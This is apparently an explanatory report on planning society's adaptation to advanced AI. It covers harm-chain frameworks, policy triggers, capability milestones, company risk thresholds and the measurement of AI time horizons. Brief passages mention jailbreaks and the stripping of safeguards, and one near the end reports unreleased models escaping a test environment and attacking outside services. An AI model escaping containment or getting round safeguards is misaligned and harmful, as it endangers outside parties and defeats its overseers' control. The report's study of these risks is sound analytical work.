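# Planning Society's Adaptation to Advanced AI: Tracking Milestones and Adjusting Policy

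## What adaptation planning for advanced AI means

Adaptation planning for advanced AI means preparing laws, institutions and infrastructure for what AI systems become able to do, and deciding beforehand which policies will change when particular capabilities or social effects arrive. Most AI policy concerns which systems companies build, what safeguards they add and whom they allow to use them. Adaptation planners instead assume that a capability exists and has spread, and work out how society should adapt to it.

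*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) supplied the framework that later writers build on. It defines adaptation as adjusting society to reduce the expected harm from AI, while holding fixed which capabilities exist and their diffusion, which is how far they have spread from their first developers to many users. It contrasts adaptation with capability-modifying interventions, which affect what AI capabilities developers build or who can get them. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues deal only with harms, but they accept that adaptation also includes getting more of the benefits. In this fuller sense, adaptation means changing society so that a capability, once it has spread, does less harm or more good.

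### The chain from a model to a harm

Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI as the end of a five-step chain: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email written for one recipient, often to get into the computer systems of the recipient's employer.

At the development step, a company trains a general-purpose model that can write persuasive messages in large numbers. The company could decline to build a model with that ability, or train the model to refuse requests for such messages. At the diffusion step, the model reaches its users. The company could release it in stages, offer it only through an online service that lets the company filter requests, or cut off customers who break its terms. Measures at these two steps are capability-modifying, while measures at later steps are adaptation.

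The next step is use, such as when a criminal automates phishing messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer. Avoidance interventions act just before this step, by making the harmful use harder or less worthwhile. The manufacturer could make its employees' names and contact details difficult to find, and the state could prosecute phishing visibly enough to deter it. Bernardi and colleagues class punishment as avoidance, even though it follows the crime, because it mainly affects people who have not yet decided to offend.

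The initial harm occurs if the messages give the criminal access to sensitive files. Defence interventions make this less likely. The manufacturer could train its staff to spot phishing, install software that warns them of suspicious emails, and limit the most sensitive files to a few people who each need a colleague's approval to open them.

Impact is the harm that follows from the break-in. In the example, the criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die as a result. Remedial interventions reduce this impact. The manufacturer could have kept misleading documents among the real ones, and its government could give employees with unwritten know-how less reason to work for that state. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plainer account by a co-author, uses the example of a phishing attack aimed at money, where the remedy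 is insurance or compensation for the victims.

The framework sorts options without ranking them. Bernardi and colleagues applied it to election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control to AI decision-makers, but did not claim that any of the measures they listed would be worth its cost.

### Why restrictions are not enough

One of their three reasons for not relying on capability-modifying interventions alone is that the cost of training a model to a given standard keeps falling. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3. A rule that covers every model above a fixed level of capability therefore applies to more developers each year, including smaller ones, and might eventually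 apply to individual citizens. Rules that cover only frontier models, the most capable at a given time, may stay workable for longer.

Safeguards also fail. Some developers leave them out, as Mistral did with some of its models so that users could test their own moderation. Small teams can cheaply remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Users of closed models bypass safeguards with jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's refusals. Models can also leak, as Meta's Llama did one week after Meta offered it to researchers on request.

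The remaining reason is that limiting a model's capabilities also harms legitimate users. A company that removes knowledge of virology from a model may hinder a bioterrorist, but it also hinders students and the scientists who fight disease. Adaptation can target the harmful act and leave the capability available to everyone else.

Bernardi and colleagues worried that readers would take this as a case for dropping restrictions. They wrote that adaptation, like restrictions, guarantees nothing, and that it should not free developers to make risky releases. People still disagree about how much weight each approach deserves.

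Climate policy has the same division. Mitigation tackles the problem at its source by cutting emissions, as capability-modifying interventions do for AI. Adaptation reduces the damage from the warming that happens anyway, through measures such as flood defences and different crops. The IPCC, the UN's climate science body, defines adaptation as adjustment to the actual or expected climate, which includes taking advantage of opportunities. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27% of total climate finance. The parallel is weaker on causes, because AI's part in a given harm is often indirect and hard to predict, far more so than the part greenhouse gases play in warming. AI also changes faster.

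### The adaptation cycle and resilience

Some adaptation happens by itself, as when pedestrians learn to be careful around cars. Bernardi and colleagues expect that adapting to AI will also take deliberate effort, and propose a three-step cycle for institutions to repeat.

The cycle starts with assessing risks. Analysts write a threat model, a description of the path from an AI system to a harm, like the phishing chain above. Before a system exists, they can draw on reports of large training runs; before its release, on evaluations (structured tests of what it can do or tends to do); and after its release, on usage data and incident reports. Earlier information gives institutions a longer adaptation buffer, the time between a clear warning of a capability and its wide availability. The US research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H used such a buffer to fund work to harden infrastructure before AI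 tools for finding software flaws had spread.

Institutions then look for ways to avoid the threat, defend against it or remedy the harm, and compare what each would cost and how far it would interfere with good uses. Sometimes no suitable response exists yet and someone has to invent one, as engineers invented the airbag.

Finally, institutions implement the responses they have chosen and measure the results, which inform the next round of risk assessment. This step can be very slow, as when societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. According to Bernardi and colleagues, the likely obstacles are a lack of shared understanding, institutions without the money or skill to act, and poor coordination between countries.

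They call a society resilient if it can carry out this cycle well. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use the word more broadly, dividing resilience measures into those that resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it and adapt afterwards. For cyberattacks, their examples include multi-factor authentication, networks split into sections to contain infections, offline backups, and incident reporting. Together, the two uses make resilience a society's capacity to adapt, and to withstand and recover from harm. These aims can conflict. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), a method for scoring countries' resilience, describes a tension between coping, which preserves a system as it is, and transformation, which may require giving it up.

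The idea of societal resilience has gained support, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes it among its research priorities. But Bengio and colleagues found little research on whether any of these measures works against AI risks in particular. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, warn that "resilience" could become an empty buzzword, and that critics may see it as a way of passing responsibility to the people who have to live with the technology.

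### Milestones, triggers and a flood warning

The three-step cycle does not commit anyone to act. Planners add that commitment by agreeing on a chain of parts before the event, as aid agencies in Bangladesh have done for monsoon floods.

| Part | Meaning | In the flood scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | A defined event (for AI, a capability or social effect) whose arrival should prompt a review or change of policy | A severe flood on the Jamuna River |
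| Indicator | A quantity that someone measures repeatedly to show how near the milestone is | Forecasts of the river, including the flow at the Bahadurabad gauging station |
| Threshold | The value of the indicator at which the milestone counts as reached | Danger levels that the agencies agree beforehand |
| Trigger | A rule, fixed in advance, that links the threshold to an action | A forecast above the threshold releases UN money |
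| Response plan | The actions, the bodies responsible and the money set aside | Aid from UN agencies to vulnerable families in five districts |
| Review | A check on how the other parts worked, with changes where they failed | A new version of the scheme in 2025 |

The plan for the first UN-coordinated season, *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action. Pilot 2020 Monsoon floods in Bangladesh*, had a two-stage trigger, with one stage to prepare and one to distribute aid. The stages used different forecasting models. Analysts at the Centre for Humanitarian Data therefore ran both against past records, and the agencies revised the thresholds so that the same flood would set off both stages. According to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*, the UN's relief coordinator approved the plan on 26 June 2020. The readiness trigger released the money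 automatically on 4 July, and full activation followed on 11 July.

The scheme ran again in July 2024, four days before the flood, according to ReliefWeb's *Anticipatory Action Activation Bangladesh, July 2024*. The UN fund paid out $6.2 million. The agencies then used lessons and impact studies from both activations to revise the scheme for 2025.

*How Can Anticipatory Action Reach Scale and Sustainability?*, a study of the Bangladesh scheme, says that a trigger helps by making action the default. Officials do not have to win an argument for spending money while the water is rising. The study also found that the scheme was limited by its separation from the government's own planning. Triggers for AI would be harder to test. The flood analysts could check their thresholds against past seasons, but no such record exists for a capability that appears for the first time.

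### Collingridge's dilemma

The case for deciding these things in advance goes back to David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can still change it easily but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the harm is clear, changing it is slow and expensive.

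*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 the car's design was easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Decades later the harms were obvious, but so much else depended on the car that changing it was very hard. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable.

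Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, and recommended making decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* describes other parts of his advice that later writers tend to neglect, such as keeping several technical options open and avoiding large fixed costs.

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, use the term "planned adaptation" only for programmes that commit in advance to re-examining a policy and systematically gather new evidence for the review. They examined 32 US initiatives for revising old rules, and only five did both. Some agencies had changed rules without studying their effects. The highway safety agency had studied the effects of its rules, but its staff knew of no case where the studies led to a change. Six of the initiatives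 were promises of regular review, and McCray and colleagues could not confirm that anyone had kept them.

Their most successful example is the US air-quality programme. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its standards for six pollutants every five years. Agency staff compile the science, outside specialists check it, and officials decide whether to change the standard. Congress also funded extra research on particulate matter, which grew into a ten-year programme to inform the coming reviews. As studies linked ill health most strongly to the smaller particles, the agency moved from limiting all suspended particles to limiting those under 10 micrometres, and later those under 2.5. But it repeatedly missed the five-year deadline and began several reviews only after lawsuits.

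Planned adjustment has drawbacks. IRGC (2018), an organisation that studies risk governance, notes in a conference summary that the prospect of changing rules can discourage investment, which is a reason to plan in advance how the rules will adapt. Croy makes the more basic objection that making a decision easy to correct costs money, and nobody in 1908 could have said how much to spend on monitoring for a kind of pollution they had not imagined. Planners therefore need some ability to predict, though Croy thinks they have a useful degree of it for many technologies. AI planners need it from the outset, because choosing a milestone means forecasting which capabilities will matter.

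### What AI could do by December 2026

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Their report also recorded 700 million or more weekly AI users and gold-medal results by AI on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. By December more than one billion people were using AI, and the strongest public models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI wrote most of the code at the leading laboratories and did a growing share of their research. These laboratories also had stronger unreleased models, while the best open-weight models were some months behind the strongest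 public ones.

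## Choosing which AI capabilities to watch for

Planners cannot test AI systems for everything, so they must pick a few capabilities whose arrival would change what society should do. They can start from a harm or benefit they care about and ask which capability would make it likely. They then need to describe that capability precisely enough that two assessors testing the same system would agree on the result.

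### From a harm to a testable statement

If a draft milestone is "AI can do office work", one assessor may think of drafting emails and another of running a payroll department for a month without help. They could test the same system honestly and report opposite results.

Suppose a labour ministry wrote this milestone because it fears sudden unemployment among accounts clerks, who check and pay suppliers' invoices. Employers would have a reason to cut these jobs once an AI system could take an invoice from arrival to payment, with little supervision, for less than a clerk costs. The ministry can therefore forget about emails and write a milestone about invoices:

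> An AI system on general sale gets the same written instructions and software access as a new clerk, and processes 1,000 invoices that assessors chose at random from the past year's records of 20 firms. It makes no more payment errors than experienced clerks make on the same invoices. People step in on fewer than 5% of the invoices, and the whole process, including their time, costs less than half as much as the clerks' work.

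The ministry would have to choose these figures itself. Easier targets would give it an earlier warning but more false alarms. It would need to define a payment error and keep the invoices secret so that developers could not train a system on them. The words "on general sale" exclude laboratory prototypes, but a ministry that wanted more warning would include them.

Even if a system passed, clerks might keep their jobs for years, because firms can be slow to buy software or move staff to other work. The ministry therefore needs a separate milestone for the social effect, such as a specified fall in the number of clerks employed. The same method works for benefits. A health ministry hoping for earlier cancer diagnosis would ask what a system would need to detect, in which patients and with how few false alarms, before clinics could rely on it.

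### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes frontier targets, which concern the best system at a given time, from fixed-capability targets, which concern a set level of ability in any system. A government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing has a frontier target. If it fears that a novice could use AI to hack the power grid, it has a fixed-capability target, because an old model that can do this is as dangerous as a new one.

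Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but reaching a given level of capability gets cheaper over time, as it did for GPT-3's level. According to Toner, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster will often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

For a frontier target, assessors need to watch only a few developers, but they need access to those developers' unreleased models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*) points out that Anthropic's public models alone fit a pattern of steady progress with one jump, at the release of its Mythos model, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when its internal models are included.

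For a fixed-capability target, assessors need two dates: when any model first reaches the level, and when almost anyone can get a model that does. The time between them is the adaptation buffer. A company that tests its own models can supply the first date, but to find the second, other assessors have to repeat the same test on cheaper and open-weight models and record what it costs to pass. They should also retest old models, because Toner warns that new techniques could suddenly make models already in wide use much better at hacking.

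Some people have told Toner that the frontier is what matters even for misuse, because defenders can use the newest model against attackers who have an older one. She thinks this will work in some cases and counts it as one of several ways to use the buffer.

### Tripwire capabilities

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed criteria for choosing milestones for catastrophic risks. A tripwire capability is one dangerous enough that it should trigger strong and possibly costly safeguards. It is the "if" in an if-then commitment. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that users cannot easily get that help. Karnofsky expected further analysis to change his list of tripwire capabilities. He is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and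 OpenAI.

According to Karnofsky, a good tripwire rests on a plausible threat model and describes a capability that might arrive fairly soon. The potential damage has to be very high, and Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. The safeguards have to be difficult to implement, because developers can adopt easy ones without waiting for a tripwire. The description also has to be clear enough to guide a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within a year or so.

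In a limit eval for biological weapons, researchers might recruit capable people without relevant expertise and ask them to carry out laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute for a dangerous pathogen. One group would have the AI model, and a control group would have only search engines and textbooks. For persuasion, specialists would try to use AI to change votes at a lower cost per vote than canvassing or television advertising, and would test their method on randomly assigned volunteers.

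These trials are slow and expensive, but they help assessors design cheaper tests of tasks that the limit eval requires. A model that fails one of these tests would probably fail the limit eval too. A model that passes the limit eval might still be less dangerous in the real world than in the test. Karnofsky argues that developers should nonetheless assume a strong possibility that it has the tripwire capability and act on that assumption, because no practical test would be left to show otherwise.

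The damage criterion suits developers better than adaptation planners. Karnofsky gives large-scale fraud as an example of a risk that may not qualify, because early cases might lead banks to invest in detection before the losses became too great. This assumes that banks adapt in time, and officials responsible for making sure they do would want a fraud milestone.

### Thresholds in company policies

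METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the safety policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. All except Cohere's covered biological weapons in some form, and six covered automated AI research.

Some of the policies have changed since METR's comparison. Anthropic now uses a July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In September, Google added tiers below its thresholds for weapons and misalignment, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026). OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The table matches Karnofsky's six tripwires with similar company thresholds.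 OpenAI's "High" level calls for safeguards before release, and its "Critical" level also calls for them during development.

| Karnofsky's tripwire | Similar company thresholds |
|---|---|
| Advising a nonexpert well enough to make and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | OpenAI (High): meaningful help for novices in creating known threats. Anthropic: significant help for people with basic technical training |
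| Raising several moderately resourced state weapons programmes to the level of a top expert team in 2023 | OpenAI (Critical): enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic: replacing the scarce specialists needed for new weapons |
| Raising a moderately resourced state's remote cyber operations to the level of the top intelligence services | OpenAI (Critical): carrying out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance |
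| Dramatically speeding up the discovery of valuable, unknown software flaws | OpenAI (Critical): finding unknown flaws in secure systems independently |
| Dramatically increasing the effect of professional persuasion per dollar | Google DeepMind: harmful manipulation |
| Doing the work of a top company's AI research teams at similar cost, or dramatically speeding up AI progress | Anthropic: replacing all its researchers at up to five times the cost, or doubling the pace of progress |

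In 2024 Karnofsky found that phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance" left assessors too much room for interpretation. OpenAI and Anthropic have since fixed part of this problem by naming a baseline. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, the measured help would shrink as ordinary tools improved, and models could become more dangerous without crossing the threshold.

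Threshold definitions still use words like "meaningful" and "significantly", and companies disagree about whether to replace them with numbers. xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, while Microsoft prefers verbal descriptions because they are more flexible. Assessors will agree more easily on a score, but a high score on questions about viruses doesn't show that a model could help someone make one. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead, and concedes that people may judge such arguments very differently.

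An assessor may also be unable to tell whether a model has reached a milestone. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Whoever writes a milestone should decide beforehand how to treat an inconclusive assessment.

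Almost all of these thresholds concern catastrophic misuse or loss of control. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it tracks only capabilities whose risks are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". A gradual loss of entry-level jobs would not meet the last criterion, since it builds up over years and governments can partly compensate for it. A few policies cover other harms, such as NVIDIA's, which includes large-scale unlawful discrimination.

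GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as laws that build on company frameworks. SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to set thresholds for catastrophic risk. Such thresholds would give a government little warning of AI's effects on jobs, schools or courts, so it would have to write its own milestones for those areas.

### Artificial general intelligence

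The usual candidate for a single milestone covering all these areas is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can outperform people at a wide variety of tasks. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, written after some commentators had described OpenAI's o3 model as AGI, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue against using it. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapons. Nobody could doubt that the bomb worked, and its use had immediate consequences, but they expect neither to be true of AGI.

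Kapoor and Narayanan sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a flaw in each:

- **Effects on the world.** OpenAI's 2018 definition was "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". No laboratory test can establish this, because it depends on how people use AI. For example, a system cannot replace a medical researcher if society does not let it run experiments on patients. The answer would come only after AI had spread, too late for a warning.
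- **Internal workings.** Some researchers ask whether a system truly understands and reasons as people do. This is very hard to observe, and AI could transform society long before it thinks like a person.
- **Behaviour in tests.** Benchmark scores are easy to observe, but developers can build systems that beat the benchmark without being useful at work.

They also argue that an announcement of AGI would not be a reason to act. Economic effects depend on new products, training and changes in how organisations work, which they expect to take decades. The danger depends partly on how much power people give a system, which they can limit however capable it becomes. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to declare that they have built AGI.

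Others think researchers can measure general intelligence. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) promote a framework that Khoja helped develop. By its measure, AI was already about halfway to AGI in October 2025, but that figure would be of little use to a school or a bank.

A better reason to use general measures is that they can warn of change in many areas at once. Tracking each area separately gives little idea of how many milestones will be reached together, yet the same ministers may have to respond to all of them from the same budgets. Toner, who otherwise favours adaptation, doubts that society would cope if several new threats and a major economic disruption came within a few years.

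A general index can show that this is becoming more likely. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That is a reason to review every plan sooner, although no ministry can tell from it which policy to change.

Capabilities may turn into useful products at very different times. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra summarises his view that systems such as travel-booking agents must be tried in the real world to learn from their failures. A general index could therefore give a false alarm in areas where this learning is slow. Kapoor and Narayanan do want early warning of one general development, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions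 of themselves. They doubt that it would lead to unlimited acceleration but accept that they could be wrong. They also note that definitions of AGI do not capture it.

### Automated AI research

Automated AI research is the hardest milestone to define. In partial automation, AI does some of the work of developing new models while people direct or supervise it. In full automation, people are no longer needed. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a scale for the stages of automation from Epoch AI, a research organisation. At AL0, AI is not involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, as Claude did for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026. At AL5, it finds a problem, decides what to do, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into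 use without human involvement.

IFP, a US think tank, separates two abilities that full automation is usually thought to require. One is software engineering, or writing the code for experiments and training runs. The other is research taste, or judging which experiments are worth trying. IFP finds clearer evidence of rapid progress in engineering than in taste.

In 2024, international scientists proposed a rule that no AI system should improve itself or another system without explicit human approval and assistance. But *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that the criteria for meaningful approval are still unclear. An engineer who approves thousands of changes without reading them might satisfy the rule.

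Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which resembles Karnofsky's tripwire, can be met in two ways. The first is full substitution, which means models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which means Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen without that help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration.

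Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their training methods three times as efficient, these gains multiply to a ninefold increase per year. Two such years give 9 × 9, or 81, so the threshold requires an 81-fold increase in one year. Anthropic stresses that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling research inputs does not necessarily double progress.

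In November 2026, people who applied this definition to Anthropic reached different conclusions. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones.

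Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, and the estimates are too rough for a cut-off at exactly twofold. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 1.9-fold speed-up ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders cannot determine whether the speed-up reached twofold, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The signs also come late. Zinner quotes an Anthropic filing in which the company admitted that it had noticed a past acceleration only afterwards.

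The milestone matters to every other plan because faster AI research could bring all other capabilities forward. If progress doubled in speed, a capability that planners expected in four years would arrive in two, or sooner if progress kept accelerating. Karnofsky estimated that the top research teams had no more than a few hundred people each, and that automation could add the equivalent of hundreds of thousands. IFP describes Mythos as a marked jump in cybersecurity capabilities, and considers a worst case in which jumps of that size come every week or every day. Defenders would then have even less time to prepare.

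Warning times could also shrink because outsiders see less of what AI companies have developed. IFP expects automation could widen the gap between the models a leading company uses internally and those it offers to the public. Anyone who tested only released models would then discover a dangerous capability long after the company had it.

IFP also allows that full automation might only keep progress at its current pace, because developers could run short of data or gains on problems with checkable answers might not carry over to messier work. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that even if research speeds up, AI will spread through the economy only as fast as people and organizations can adapt to it. If they are right, faster research would shorten the warning time for cyberattacks much more than for job losses, because a few people with a capable model can carry out an attack, while job losses depend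 on decisions by thousands of employers.

Waiting for full automation would leave very little time for any of these plans. Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. One could be based on the share of a company's research that AI leads at AL4.

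## Measuring what AI systems can do

To judge whether AI has reached a milestone, assessors need a measurement and an estimate of its error. They can time AI against people on a set of tasks, combine scores from many tests into an index, use evaluations by government institutes, or run trials in which some people work with AI and others work without it. Any of these methods can have errors large enough to change a policy decision.

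### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Task length here means the time a skilled person needs. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually finishes such tasks several times faster than the person, so the horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model can work alone.

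METR first works out how long each task in its test suite takes people. In early 2026 the suite had 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Researchers estimate the times for the remaining tasks. A model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

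METR fits a curve to these results. It gives the model's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The slope β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. In early 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours and their 80% horizon at about 1.5 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Those two figures imply a β of 2/3. On the same curve, a model would have a 20% chance of completing a 96-hour task, but METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it could not check this prediction.

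Horizons have grown quickly. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy Lee lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In January 2026, METR put the long-run doubling time at 196 days, which means the horizon grows about 3.6-fold each year.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year.

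### How wrong a time horizon can be

In March 2026, METR examined the main sources of error in its estimates. It often used Claude Opus 4.6 as its example because that model was closest to the limit of the task suite.

| Source of error | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| The shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower with other reasonable curves |
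| Public tasks, which a model could have seen in training | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 without them, but within 5–10% for most models |
| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, though anything from 0% to 60% is possible |

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on the public tasks. METR suspects that the 40% drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. Estimates of how long people take are especially uncertain for long tasks. In January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more.

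The curve can also give a model a lower estimated horizon when its results improve. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks, so METR tried changing all its results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve was steeper without the easy failures.

METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The interval accounts for the choice of tasks but not for errors in the human completion times.

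Even with perfect estimates, a doubling of the time horizon might not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. It found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

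### Test tasks and real work

A time horizon of a week does not mean that AI can do a week of an employee's job. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. They also need no knowledge of a particular workplace, so METR compares its task times to those of a new hire or freelance contractor.

AI does worse on tasks that call for judgement. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

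In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The task length at which they succeeded half the time was therefore a few hours at most, far below the working week on METR's tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between real work and benchmark-based forecasts is widening. But OpenAI warns that its staff may give agents different tasks as models improve. If those tasks are harder, the success rate will understate progress.

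A labour ministry should not use METR's figure to estimate how many office jobs AI could do. The figure is more useful for tracking software and cyber capabilities, which are closer to the tasks METR tests.

### Combined indexes

An index combines scores from many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, uses a statistical model that jointly estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each AI model. Epoch can then compare models that were tested on different benchmarks.

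Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer versions of their leading models. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. At that rate, a two-point lead equals less than two months of progress.

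The overall score hides differences between areas. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index, but its software engineering score of 164 was below Fable 5.1's 167. A planner worried about cyberattacks would need the separate scores.

A one-point rise on the index also does not always represent the same gain in capability. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has such a unit. A small rise in score might reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse. Indexes are therefore better at ranking models than at showing how far apart they are.

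### Government evaluations

Governments also run their own tests of models. The UK AI Security Institute publishes reports on trends in frontier models. It estimated that GPT-6 Astra has a 50% time horizon of 30 minutes on mathematics alone when it can't write out its reasoning.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a similar test by other researchers on a wider set of tasks. Astra solved too many of the tasks for the researchers to estimate its time horizon confidently, so they reported a range of 8 minutes to 1 hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

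Testing capable agents can itself cause harm. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked outside services. IFP notes that the UK institute has since reported a similar but less complex incident of its own.

### Trials with and without AI

The most direct way to measure whether AI helps people is a trial. Researchers randomly choose which people or tasks get AI, then compare the speed or quality of the work. The result is a percentage difference, and its error depends mainly on the number of people and tasks.

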